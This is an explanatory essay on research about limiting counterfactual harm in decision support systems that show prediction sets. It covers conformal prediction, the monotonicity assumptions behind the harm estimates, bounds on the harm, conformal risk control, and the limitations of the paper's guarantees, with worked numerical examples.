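# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez on controlling counterfactual harm in decision support systems

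## When does a decision support system harm the person it is meant to help?

A decision support system is software that helps a person make a decision but leaves the final choice to them. Many such systems handle classification tasks, where each case has one true answer from a fixed range of options, such as which disease a patient has or which animal a photograph shows. The usual system suggests a single answer, and the person judges how far to trust it. A newer kind shows a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and requires the person to choose from it. People answer more accurately on average when the lists are well chosen. But when a list omits the true answer, a person who would have found it alone cannot give it.

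*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines this loss as counterfactual harm and gives a method for keeping it rare. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez is a faculty member at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, where he works on human-centred machine learning. Eleni Straitouri is his doctoral student, and Suhas Thejaswi is a postdoctoral researcher at the same institute.

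### How the system builds its list

The list comes from a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to give every possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The scores for one case add up to 1, and a higher score means that the classifier rates the answer as more likely. The designer then picks a threshold, λ, also between 0 and 1. The system sorts the answers by score, puts the top one on the list whatever its score, and adds every other answer that scores at least 1 − λ. With L possible answers, and m(j) for the score of the answer in place j, the list holds the first k answers, where

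k = 1 + Σ 1{m(j) ≥ 1 − λ}, summed over j = 2, …, L

and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose there are sixteen categories, and for one photograph the classifier gives cat 0.60, dog 0.25 and bear 0.10, with the remaining 0.05 spread evenly over the other thirteen. At λ = 0.5, an answer needs a score of at least 0.5 to be listed, so the list contains only "cat". At λ = 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.2 and "dog" is added. At λ = 0.92, "bear" is added too. At λ = 1, the list contains all sixteen categories, and the person is in effect working alone. Raising λ can add answers but never removes any, so every longer list contains all the shorter ones.

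Apart from always listing the top answer, this is a standard form of conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting the threshold from data. The designer takes a calibration set of past cases with known true answers and computes, for each case, 1 minus the score the classifier gave to the true answer. This is the lowest λ at which the list would have included the true answer. If the designer sets λ so that about 95% of these numbers fall at or below it, the list will contain the true answer in about 95% of new cases from the same source. This holds even for a bad classifier, though it needs longer lists. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that with m calibration cases, the average rate lies between 95% and 95% plus 1/(m + 1), which for 120 cases means at most 95.8%.

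Decision support systems aim for complementarity, in which the person and the system together are more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone. When a system suggests a single answer, the result depends on the person's sense of when to follow it and when to overrule it, and researchers had found no reliable way to ensure that people do not end up worse off. Requiring the person to choose from a short list can achieve complementarity without relying on that judgment. The classifier removes the answers it scores as very unlikely, and the person uses their own knowledge to choose among the few that remain. This can improve on both if the person and the classifier tend to make mistakes on different cases.

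A shorter list makes the question easier, but it also leaves out the true answer more often, and then a mistake is certain. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) measured the first effect with 2,751 people who gave 194,407 answers about noisy images in sixteen categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8%. Shorter lists made people more accurate as long as the list contained the true answer and the image was not already too easy. In earlier simulations on real data, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues found that an expert with the system could make over 72% fewer errors than the classifier alone. That figure depends on a simplified model of how people choose from lists, so it deserves less weight than results from people who used them.

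In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) proved that other lists can give higher average accuracy than conformal ones, and that finding the best lists is computationally intractable in general. They offer a simple algorithm that does at least as well as conformal prediction for a large class of models of the expert.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a person faces 100 cases and would get 77 right unaided. The system's list omits the true answer in 4 of those 77 cases and in 3 of the other 23, so the person is now certain to get all seven wrong. Suppose also that they still get the other 73 of those 77 right (the next section examines this assumption, counterfactual monotonicity), and that the shorter list lets them find the true answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the list contains it but they would have been wrong alone.

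| | Right with the system | Wrong with the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 73 | 4 | 77 |
| Wrong unaided | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 77% to 85%, which is complementarity if the classifier alone would be right in fewer than 85% of cases. The system helps in 12 cases and harms in 4, and the difference of 8 equals the gain in percentage points. The change in accuracy always equals the share of cases helped minus the share harmed, because the cases in which the person is right either way (73 here) count towards both accuracies and cancel in the subtraction.

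Comparing accuracy with and without the system therefore does not show how much harm it did. If the number of correct predictions rises from 77 to 85 out of 100, the system could have helped in 8 cases and harmed in none, or helped in all 23 cases the person would have got wrong and harmed in 15 others. Anyone who chooses λ for accuracy alone has no reason to prefer the first system to the second.

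The same arithmetic applies outside decision support. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but the first treatment kills nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10% of the total. Richens and colleagues prove in general that the change in expected utility (average well-being on a chosen scale) from an action, relative to a default action, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

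### Defining the harm

These examples reflect a philosophical view of harm called the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it. Straitouri and colleagues use a structural causal model to make this comparison between what happened and what would have happened precise.

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a fixed rule for computing each one from its causes. Some inputs come from outside the model and stand for whatever it leaves unexplained. In the model of a decision support system, one outside input, V, determines the case's visible features, X, and its true answer, Y. Another, U, stands for the individual characteristics of the person deciding. The threshold and the features determine the list, and a final rule computes the person's answer, Ŷ, from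 U, V and the list. To find out what would have happened with a different list, one changes the threshold and computes the answer again, keeping U and V fixed so that the person and the case stay the same. The model gives the question a definite meaning, but answering it takes further assumptions, because in practice nobody knows the rule by which a radiologist picks an answer.

Definition 1 of the paper starts from a case with features x and true answer y, on which the person, working alone, has answered ŷ. The counterfactual harm that a system with threshold λ would have caused is

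h_λ(x, y, ŷ) = E[ max{0, 1{ŷ = y} − 1{Ŷ = y}} ]

where Ŷ is the answer that the same person would have given with the list, and E averages over whatever remains uncertain about the person and the case once x, y and ŷ are known. If the person was wrong alone, the difference inside the braces is 0 or −1, and the harm is 0. If the person was right alone, the harm is the probability that they would have gone wrong with the system. The average counterfactual harm, H(λ), is the mean of h over all cases:

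H(λ) = P(the person is right unaided and wrong with the system)

For the hundred cases, H(λ) is 0.04. The denominator is all cases, including those the person would have got wrong anyway. The 4 harmed cases are about 5.2% of the 77 the person got right on their own. At λ = 1 the harm is zero because the list then restricts nothing. The "max" in the formula keeps the 12 helped cases from offsetting the 4 harmed ones. Without it, the average would be the change in accuracy with its sign reversed.

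Under Definition 1, a system harms an individual if the decision maker would have made a worse decision about that individual with the system than without it. The individual is often someone other than the decision maker, such as a patient or a defendant, who never sees the list. The formula scores only the decision, so it leaves out what follows from a wrong diagnosis, which determines whether it does the patient any damage.

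H(λ) also gives every error the same weight, which the authors list as a limitation. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole counts as much as confusing two mild rashes. Suppose that a doctor alone would have mistaken the melanoma for another skin cancer, but calls it a harmless mole when using the list. Both answers are wrong, so the formula records no harm, although the patient may have missed a timely biopsy. H(λ) measures only how often a system turns a right answer into a wrong one, so a hospital that cares about consequences would also need to know how serious the errors are.

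### Why the authors start from the unaided decision

Richens and colleagues had already given a formula of nearly the same form, but they start from the action somebody performed and the outcome that followed, and ask how much better the outcome would have been under the default action. For a decision support system, if the default is the unaided decision, this means starting from an answer the person gave with the system and asking whether they would have been right without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from an answer the person gave alone and ask whether using the system would have changed it from right to wrong.

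Averaged over all cases, the two definitions give the same number, because both count the cases in which the same person is right alone and wrong with the list. But they require different evidence. Collecting the answers people give with a system means deploying it first, which may itself cause harm. Unaided answers often already exist in the records of people who did the job before they had the software. Gomez Rodriguez and his coauthors call their version more practical for this reason.

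Straitouri and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast with Richens and colleagues, who do compute expected harm before anyone acts but assume that the causal model is known. That assumption may be reasonable for a well-studied drug, but it is a strong one to make about how a person picks from a list, so the choice of Straitouri and colleagues seems right here.

Other formal accounts of harm do not use the simple comparison. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) hold that an event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. Their definition of causation includes cases where something else would have caused the same bad outcome a moment later. On this view, one could ask whether the list caused the errors in the 3 cases where it omitted the true answer and the person would have been wrong anyway. Those cases are harmless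 under H(λ).

### Can counterfactual harm rank options in a circle?

In *Counterfactual Harm* (December 2025), Sawant and Stensrud more directly challenge the literature that Richens and colleagues belong to. They describe an invented trial of treatments for latent tuberculosis, with six outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | death within a year (1) for 1/6 of patients; latent tuberculosis (4) for 5/6 |
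| Strong antibiotics | extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) for 1/2; cure with side effects (5) for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) for 5/6; cure without side effects (6) for 1/6 |

One rule for comparing two treatments is to switch to the new one if a patient is at least as likely to benefit as to be harmed. A trial shows each patient under only one treatment, so these probabilities are known only within limits, but the limits can be tight enough to apply the rule. In one example, between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, so the doctor switches to strong antibiotics. Between 1/2 and 2/3 do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the doctor switches again. Yet between 2/3 and 5/6 do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing, so following the rule twice has led to a treatment that fails the rule when compared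 directly with no treatment.

The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients do better but not how much better they do, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Sawant and Stensrud propose to give each outcome a numerical utility and to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard of care. Each treatment then has a single number, so the comparisons can't form a circle. But the order of the treatments depends on the utilities, and Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that some choice of utilities will produce any order. If the six outcomes score 1 to 6, all three treatments tie at 3.5. With scores of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and leaving the patient untreated comes last, while 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 give the reverse order.

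The tuberculosis circle depends on a changing baseline, which is no treatment in the first comparison and strong antibiotics in the second. H(λ) avoids such circles because it compares every system with the same baseline, the person's unaided decision. If three systems have H values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, the first causes the least harm and the third the most, so the third cannot also rank as less harmful than the first.

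Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give this reply in general form in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They show that rankings can be circular if one judges each pair of options separately, but not if one judges all options against a single fixed set. Even then, the order of two options can depend on which third option is in the set. This is a small worry for H(λ), because each threshold is compared only with the unaided decision, so the designer can add or drop thresholds without changing the order of those that remain.

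A designer might want to compare two systems, P and Q, directly, without comparing each to the unaided decision. Replacing P with Q does harm in the cases where the person is right with P and wrong with Q, and the reverse switch does harm in the opposite cases. Adding the cases in which the person is right with both systems to each group gives the accuracy of P and the accuracy of Q, respectively. So the difference between the two harms is the difference between the two accuracies, and Sawant and Stensrud's rule becomes "switch if the new system is at least as accurate". That rule cannot produce a cycle either, and they agree that the problem disappears when an outcome can only be good or bad.

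They add that weighting harm more heavily than benefit can make the two approaches disagree even then. For example, if one harmed case counts as much as four helped ones, the system in the hundred-case example fails (12 helped against 4 × 4 = 16), although it raises accuracy by eight points. But this disagreement can't lead the designer back to the starting system, because every switch that passes the stricter test either changes nothing or raises accuracy by helping in more cases than it harms.

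The reply that relies on outcomes being simply right or wrong would no longer hold if someone extended Definition 1 to weigh errors by their consequences, as the paper suggests. Direct comparisons between systems could then form a cycle, as they do for the tuberculosis treatments, and only the fixed baseline would still rule one out. Sawant and Stensrud also object that nobody observes both of the outcomes being compared, and this applies to H(λ) as it stands. A patient takes only one treatment, and a person sees a case either without the list or with it already in view.

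## Can the harm be estimated before the system is used?

To observe H(λ) directly, a researcher would need two answers to the same case from the same person in the same state of mind, one with all options open and one with the list. Asking the person twice does not work, because having already studied a blurred photograph influences the second answer. Giving the list to a random half of the participants shows how often people are right in each condition, but not whether those who are right with the list would also have been right without it.

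In an example from *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025), Alice recovers after receiving a treatment in a trial, and no experiment can prove or disprove that she would have stayed ill without it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) states more generally that an experiment cannot run the same mechanism twice on the same unit with conflicting inputs. In a decision support system, the mechanism takes a person, a case and a list and produces an answer, and H(λ) depends on its output for two different lists.

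Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it, as is the case for average accuracy. A quantity is partially identifiable if unlimited data would rule out some values but still leave a range. Collecting more data of the same kind gives more precise estimates of the ends of that range, but does not shrink the range to a single value.

A designer who has only the records of unaided decisions can run the classifier on the hundred cases from the earlier example, see which lists it would have produced, and sort the cases into four groups.

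| | List contains the true answer | List omits the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 73 | 4 |
| Wrong unaided | 20 | 3 |

The system would certainly have done harm in the 4 cases at the top right and could not have done any in the 23 cases in the bottom row. The other 73 are uncertain. If the list would have misled the person in none of them, H(λ) is 4%, and if in all of them, it is 77%. Both figures are consistent with the records, so a useful estimate needs an assumption about how people choose from lists.

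### Assuming that a shorter list never misleads

Straitouri and colleagues begin with an assumption that sets the harm in those 73 cases to zero. Counterfactual monotonicity holds that a person who finds the true answer in a longer list would also have found it in any shorter list that contains it. Write f for the rule in the causal model that computes an answer from the person's characteristics u, the case v and the list C_λ(x). The assumption is that

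1{f(u, v, C_λ(x)) = y} ≥ 1{f(u, v, C_λ′(x)) = y}

for every person and every case, whenever the shorter list C_λ(x) contains the true answer y and the longer list C_λ′(x) contains everything on the shorter one. Since u and v are the same on both sides, the inequality compares each person with themselves.

The harm in a single case then follows from what the person did alone and what the list contains:

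- If the person was wrong alone, the harm is 0 by definition.
- If the person was right alone and the list omits the true answer, they must go wrong with the list, so the harm is 1.
- If the person was right alone and the list contains the true answer, the assumption applies. Working alone is the same as using the longest list, with λ′ = 1. The person found the true answer there, so they would also have found it in the shorter list, and the harm is 0.

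This gives Proposition 1 of the paper:

h_λ(x, y, ŷ) = 1{ŷ = y and y ∉ C_λ(x)}

H(λ) = P(the person is right unaided and the list omits the true answer)

Old records and the classifier provide everything on the right-hand side, so the harm can be estimated without anyone using the system. For the hundred cases, the estimated harm is 4%.

The assumption holds exactly for anyone who privately ranks all the options and gives the highest-ranked one available. If the true answer is their favourite among sixteen options, it is still their favourite when the list is cut to three. The assumption fails when seeing the list changes the ranking. For example, someone might glance at a blurred photograph of a dog and answer "dog" without considering anything else. Given the list "dog, bear", the same person learns that the software rates a bear as possible, looks again, notices a rounded ear and answers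 "bear". The list contained the true answer but still caused the mistake, a harm that Proposition 1 leaves out. If this happened in 5% of the 73 cases, H(λ) would be about 7.7%, nearly twice the estimate.

No experiment can show how often this happens, because the inequality compares two answers and only one of them can ever exist. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, who introduced the assumption, base it on psychology and marketing studies suggesting that more options make a choice harder. Such studies support a claim about people on average, which is weaker than a claim about every person and every case.

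The assumption also presupposes part of the answer. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives monotonicity as an example of an extra assumption that can make up for what experiments cannot measure. For a medical treatment, monotonicity means the treatment harms nobody, and *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) accordingly classes it as an assumption that no trial can replace. For a decision support system, it means a list harms nobody as long as it contains the true answer. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) relies on the similar idea that correct predictions cause no harm. Straitouri and colleagues admit that nobody can verify their version and advise caution about using Proposition 1 where the stakes are high.

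### Assuming that shorter lists help on average

Their alternative is interventional monotonicity, which requires only that people are on average at least as accurate with a shorter list, provided it contains the true answer. For every case with features x and true answer y, and for the same pairs of lists as before,

P(Ŷ = y with the list C_λ(x)) ≥ P(Ŷ = y with the list C_λ′(x))

Suppose ten people look at the photograph of the dog. Seven would be right alone, and eight would be right with a list of two. The list might help one person and mislead nobody, or it might mislead two of the seven and help all three of the others. Interventional monotonicity holds in both cases, but counterfactual monotonicity holds only in the first. An experiment can check interventional monotonicity, the weaker assumption, because the two averages can come from different people.

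To see what it implies, split the harm according to whether the list contains the true answer:

H(λ) = P(right unaided, list omits y) + P(right unaided, list contains y, wrong with the list)

The records give the probability of harm from an omitted answer, which is 4% in the example. The probability of harm from a list that contains the true answer is unknown, but it cannot be negative, so H(λ) is at least 4%.

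The upper bound takes two steps. The people who are right alone and wrong with a list that contains the true answer are some of those who are wrong with such a list, so the unknown probability is at most P(list contains y, wrong with the list). By interventional monotonicity with λ′ = 1, people make no more errors with these lists than they would make alone on the same cases. The unknown probability is therefore at most P(list contains y, wrong unaided), which the records also give. The result is Proposition 2:

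P(right unaided, list omits y) ≤ H(λ) ≤ P(right unaided, list omits y) + P(wrong unaided, list contains y)

For the hundred cases, the harm lies between 4% and 24%. The upper bound adds the 4 omissions to the 20 cases in which the person was wrong when deciding alone and the list contains the true answer. The lower bound holds without either monotonicity assumption, as long as people must choose from the list. It equals the estimate in Proposition 1, so a designer who relies on counterfactual monotonicity when it is false will underestimate the harm.

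### Testing the weaker assumption

The test data come from the study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, who recruited 2,751 participants on the online platform Prolific. They randomly picked 120 of the study's 1,200 noisy images as a calibration set. For every image, they computed every list that a conformal system could show using that calibration set and the image classifier VGG19. They spread the resulting 19,200 combinations of image and list over 715 questionnaires, so that different people saw the same image with lists of different lengths.

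The researchers had too few answers to test the assumption on each image separately, so they sorted the images into five groups by how often people got them right, and the people into a more accurate and a less accurate half. Within these groups, they compared accuracy across list lengths, counting only lists that contained the true answer. Grouping by difficulty also reduces a possible bias. A short list usually contains the true answer only if the image is easy for the classifier, and such images may also be easy for people, which would make short lists look more helpful than they are.

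Shorter lists helped both halves, except on very easy images, where people were almost always right whatever the length. Straitouri and colleagues later repeated the analysis separately for each true answer, because their version of the assumption is stated that way. They divided images into four groups by difficulty and people into two groups by competence, and found the same pattern for bottles, ovens and the other categories.

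The exception for easy images has little effect on Proposition 2. If nearly everyone answers correctly with the list, the list cannot be harming many of them. The upper bound also requires the inequality to hold only on average over all the cases in which the list contains the true answer, so the bound still holds if short lists make people slightly less accurate on a few images, as long as other images offset this.

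Counterfactual monotonicity implies interventional monotonicity, so a clear failure of this test would have been evidence against both. Passing the test does not establish counterfactual monotonicity, because a list can mislead some people while helping a larger number.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also ran a sensitivity analysis for violations of the stronger assumption, but it measured accuracy, not harm. Their study includes algorithms that search for the most accurate threshold by testing thresholds on one person after another. Counterfactual monotonicity speeds up the search because when someone picks the true answer from a list of five, the algorithms can also count a success for every shorter list that contains it, without asking anyone else.

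The researchers created violations of interventional monotonicity by taking a share of the images and shuffling the right and wrong results for each one among the lists that contained its true answer, so that list length no longer affected accuracy. They used interventional monotonicity as a stand-in for counterfactual monotonicity because nobody can count violations of the latter. Even when they shuffled the results for every image, one algorithm found a threshold whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best available.

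This result is reassuring for someone who wants an accurate system, but it doesn't show how far off the harm estimate in Proposition 1 would be, because an algorithm can find a good threshold without information about whom the lists mislead. It also weakens the paper's argument that the algorithms' good performance suggests the assumption may hold. An algorithm that still finds a good threshold after the shuffling would probably have found one whether or not the assumption was true.

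### How loose is the upper bound?

Proposition 2 has experimental support, but its upper bound is often too high to be very useful. At λ = 1 the true harm is zero, yet the bound equals the unaided error rate, which is 23% in the example. The bound is also too high at λ = 0, where the list contains a single answer and the person has no choice. The harm is then exactly the share of cases in which the person is right unaided and the classifier is wrong. The bound adds every case in which the person is wrong unaided and the classifier is right, although the system can only help in those cases.

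Rearranging the formula shows why the bound moves so little between these extremes:

upper bound = unaided error rate + P(right unaided, list omits y) − P(wrong unaided, list omits y)

For the hundred cases, this is 23 + 4 − 3 = 24. The bound moves far from the unaided error rate only if the lists often omit the true answer and people working alone are right on either most or few of those cases.

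In the experiments by Straitouri and colleagues, the upper bound on harm was about 0.23 at every threshold for the noisiest images with the VGG19 classifier. People working alone also got about 23% of these images wrong, so they must have been right on about half of the images that the classifier got wrong. A designer who looked only at this bound could not tell a system that lists all sixteen categories, which harms nobody, from one that allows only one answer. The researchers acknowledge that the gap between their bounds is often large, and they suggest looking for other natural assumptions that would narrow it.

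### What aided answers would add

More data could narrow the gap without a new assumption. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the tightest possible bounds on the share of people whom a treatment harms, given the results of a randomised trial. If a share p of patients do well without the treatment and a share q do well with it, then

max(0, p − q) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

The treatment cannot harm more people than would have done well without it, or more than do badly with it. In the example, accuracy is 77% without it and 85% with it, so the harm is between 0 and 15%.

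Kallus narrows the range by applying the formula separately to people with different observable characteristics and averaging the results. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, show that dividing people into finer groups never widens the range, and that four well-chosen groups are enough to reach the narrowest one.

Straitouri and colleagues do not use these bounds, but one can apply them to the hundred cases. The true answer does not depend on the list, so one can group the cases by whether the list contains it. In the 7 cases where the list omits it, people get 4 right alone and none with the list, so the formula gives exactly 4 harmed cases. In the other 93, people get 73 right alone and 85 with the list. They make 8 errors with the list, so between 0 and 8 of these cases are harmed. The total harm is therefore between 4% and 12%. The upper bound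 is half that of Proposition 2 because, in those 93 cases, it counts the 8 errors people make with the list instead of the 20 they make alone. The calculation uses neither monotonicity assumption.

Dividing the cases into finer groups could narrow the range further. Suppose 78 of the 93 cases are easy, and people get 70 of them right alone and 77 with the list. In the 15 hard cases, they get 3 right alone and 8 with the list. The list can have harmed at most 1 easy case, because people got only 1 wrong with it. It can have harmed at most 3 hard cases, because people would have got only 3 right alone. The range becomes 4% to 8%. It will rarely shrink to a single number. Kallus proves that the share harmed is identifiable only if, for almost every kind of person whom the change affects, the outcome is certain under one of the two options. A list that omits the true answer meets this condition,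 because everyone who uses it gets the case wrong.

The drawback is that people have to use the system, which Straitouri and colleagues wanted to avoid. But the decisions don't have to be live. Radiologists could read archived scans with known diagnoses, some with lists and some without, so no patient's care would depend on the answers. No radiologist would have to read the same scan twice, because the formula uses only the accuracy on each group of cases in each condition. For the noisy images, the 2,751-person study already recorded answers with every list that its system could show, so researchers could calculate the narrower bounds from existing data.

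## How is harm kept below a chosen limit, and what does that cost in accuracy?

A designer can use old records to estimate the harm at each threshold, λ, and then choose the smallest λ whose estimated harm is within the limit, α. This simple method can select a threshold whose harm on new cases exceeds α, because the records are only a sample and may happen to contain few of the cases that the threshold harms.

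Straitouri and colleagues correct for this with conformal risk control. Ordinary conformal prediction limits how often a list omits the true answer. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended it to any loss that has a maximum and never increases as the list grows. In one of their tests, a program marked the parts of a gut image that might belong to a polyp, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. They set a limit of 10% and used 1,000 images to choose the threshold for marking a pixel. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss on the remaining images averaged 9.87%.

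### Choosing the threshold

Here the loss is 1 for a harmful omission, meaning that the person was right unaided and the list omits the true answer, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Collect n past cases with known true answers and unaided predictions.
2. For each λ, run the classifier on these cases and count the harmful omissions, K(λ).
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1.
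4. Find the smallest λ for which the result is at most α, and accept it and every larger λ.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the smallest accepted threshold as

λ̂(α) = inf{ λ : n/(n + 1) · Ĥₙ(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α }

where Ĥₙ(λ) = K(λ)/n is the share of calibration cases with a harmful omission, and "inf" picks the lowest λ that meets the condition. With this threshold, the probability of a harmful omission in a new case is at most α.

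If one value of λ keeps harm below the limit, the designer can also accept every larger value, because lengthening a list never removes the true answer from it. Whether a person is right unaided does not depend on λ. If they are, the loss is 1 until the list is long enough to include the true answer, and 0 from then on. The designer can therefore pick the most accurate threshold in the accepted range without weakening the guarantee. The records do not show which threshold that is, since they contain no answers from people using lists.

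None of this requires an assumption about how people choose from lists. Counterfactual monotonicity is needed only to show that harmful omissions account for all the harm. If it is false, Theorem 1 still limits harmful omissions, but not the harm from lists that contain the true answer.

### An example with 99 cases

Suppose the designer has 99 calibration cases, and the person answered 76 of them correctly without help. The counts below are invented and change only at the thresholds shown.

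| λ | Harmful omissions | (K + 1)/100 | Passes at 5% | Passes at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9% | no | no |
| 0.6 | 6 | 7% | no | no |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5% | yes | no |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4% | yes | no |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1% | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1% | yes | yes |

A limit of 5% allows at most 4 harmful omissions, so the designer can use any λ from 0.8 upwards. A limit of 1% allows none, so λ must be at least 0.99.

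The added 1 counts the new case as if it were certain to be a harmful omission. This correction can be justified by ranking the 99 old cases and the new one by how high λ must be before the harmful omission disappears. If all 100 cases come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. At the threshold that leaves 4 harmful omissions among the old cases, the new case suffers one only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. Without the correction, a designer with 100 old cases would accept 5 harmful omissions, and the probability of one in a new case would be 6/101, or about 5.9%.

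With only 98 cases, a threshold with no harmful omissions scores 1/99, just over 1%. No threshold then passes the 1% test, not even λ = 1, which cannot harm anyone. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle this by setting the threshold to its highest value, which here means listing every answer. In general, a limit of α requires at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%.

### Limiting harm under the weaker assumption

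A designer who accepts only interventional monotonicity, the testable assumption, can instead limit the upper bound in Proposition 2. That bound counts harmful omissions plus all cases in which the person was wrong unaided and the list contains the true answer, where the list could only have helped. As lists grow, harmful omissions become rarer and these other cases more common, so the total can rise or fall. Conformal risk control does not work directly on such a total, because Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise with λ, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the limit.

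Straitouri and colleagues therefore limit the two parts separately. Theorem 2 applies the same test to rescuable cases but looks for the highest λ that passes:

λ̌(α) = sup{ λ : n/(n + 1) · Ĝₙ(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α }

where Ĝₙ(λ) is the share of calibration cases that are rescuable. Corollary 2 then splits the harm limit. The designer allots a part α′ to harmful omissions and the rest, α − α′, to rescuable cases, and accepts every λ with

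λ̂(α′) ≤ λ ≤ λ̌(α − α′)

In the example, the person was wrong unaided in 23 of the 99 cases. Suppose 15 of these are rescuable at λ = 0, 19 at λ = 0.8, 20 at λ = 0.9 and all 23 at λ = 1. With a limit of 25%, split into 5% for harmful omissions and 20% for rescuable cases, the accepted range runs from 0.8 to 0.9. With a limit of 5%, the range is empty however the designer splits the limit, because the value for rescuable cases alone is (15 + 1)/100 = 16% even at λ = 0, where they are rarest.

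A value of λ is accepted only if its estimated upper bound on harm is far enough below α to allow for two corrections. For the noisiest images with VGG19, the upper bound stayed near 23%, so a limit of 5% would almost always leave no accepted values. The designer could still use λ = 1, but the system would then give no help. In this setting, the weaker assumption is not enough to justify any limit that a hospital would want.

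Other ways of handling the total would not solve this problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing each loss with its highest value at any larger λ, so that the loss can no longer rise as λ increases. But every case the person got wrong unaided is rescuable at λ = 1, so it would count as a full loss at every λ, and no λ could meet a limit below the unaided error rate. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives guarantees for losses that both rise and fall, though these are looser when adding or removing a single case changes the loss more. Such a method might make the split unnecessary, but it would still control the same loose upper bound.

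### What the guarantee covers

The probability in Theorem 1 is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as in the general theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). A designer has only one calibration set, so the system built from it may cause more harm than α.

For conformal prediction, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula for how much results vary between calibration sets. The same formula applies to harmful omissions if the classifier's scores have no ties and one-answer lists would clearly exceed the limit. With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the true rate of harmful omissions at λ̂ follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution. Its mean is 5%, but the rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 7% for about 17%. Increasing the number of cases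 to 999 reduces the standard deviation of the rate from 2.2 to 0.7 percentage points. A designer with 99 cases who wants to be 95% sure of staying within 5% can allow only 1 harmful omission among them instead of 4.

Corollary 1 is therefore too strong as written. It equates Λ(α), the set of all thresholds whose average counterfactual harm is at most α, with the set of all λ ≥ λ̂(α). But Λ(α) depends only on the population of cases, while λ̂(α) varies with the calibration set, so the two sets cannot be equal in general. Theorem 1 supports only the weaker claim that the average harm is at most α when also averaged over calibration sets. Corollary 2 has the same problem, since it places the accepted range inside Λ(α) for every calibration set.

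The guarantee also applies only to the average over people and cases. A system meets a 5% limit if it harms nobody in 90% of cases and turns half the decisions in the other 10% from right to wrong. That 10% might be patients from one ethnic group, and Straitouri and colleagues warn that limiting only the average may lead to large disparities between demographic groups. Or it might be the patients of a specialist who recognises a rare disease that the classifier almost never lists. One remedy is to choose a separate threshold for each group, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes for conformal prediction. For a 1% limit, each group then needs at least 99 calibration cases of its own.

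A limit on harm as a share of all cases is also looser for systems whose users are often wrong, because those users have fewer right answers to lose. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, instead limit harm as a share of the cases the person got right. In their system, the person first proposes a list of answers, and the software then adds some and removes others. Harm occurs when the true answer was on the person's list but is missing from the final one. If the designer in the example used this denominator, only the 76 cases the person got right would count, and a 5% limit would allow 2 harmful omissions instead of 4.

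Finally, new cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A new scanner or a change of staff could break this condition. The system itself could also break it because, as Noorani and colleagues point out, people may adjust their own proposals as they learn what the software is good at. The online version of their method makes no assumption about the data and updates its thresholds after each case, once the true answer is known. But it needs the person's own proposal for every case, and a system that shows its list straight away doesn't collect one.

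### Accuracy under a harm limit

Raising λ to prevent a few harmful omissions also lengthens the lists in many other cases, which makes the choice harder. Straitouri and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet16H, a public dataset of 32,431 unaided answers that 145 people gave about noisy versions of 1,200 photographs. They left out the highest of its four noise levels because people did poorly on it, and built lists with five classifiers.

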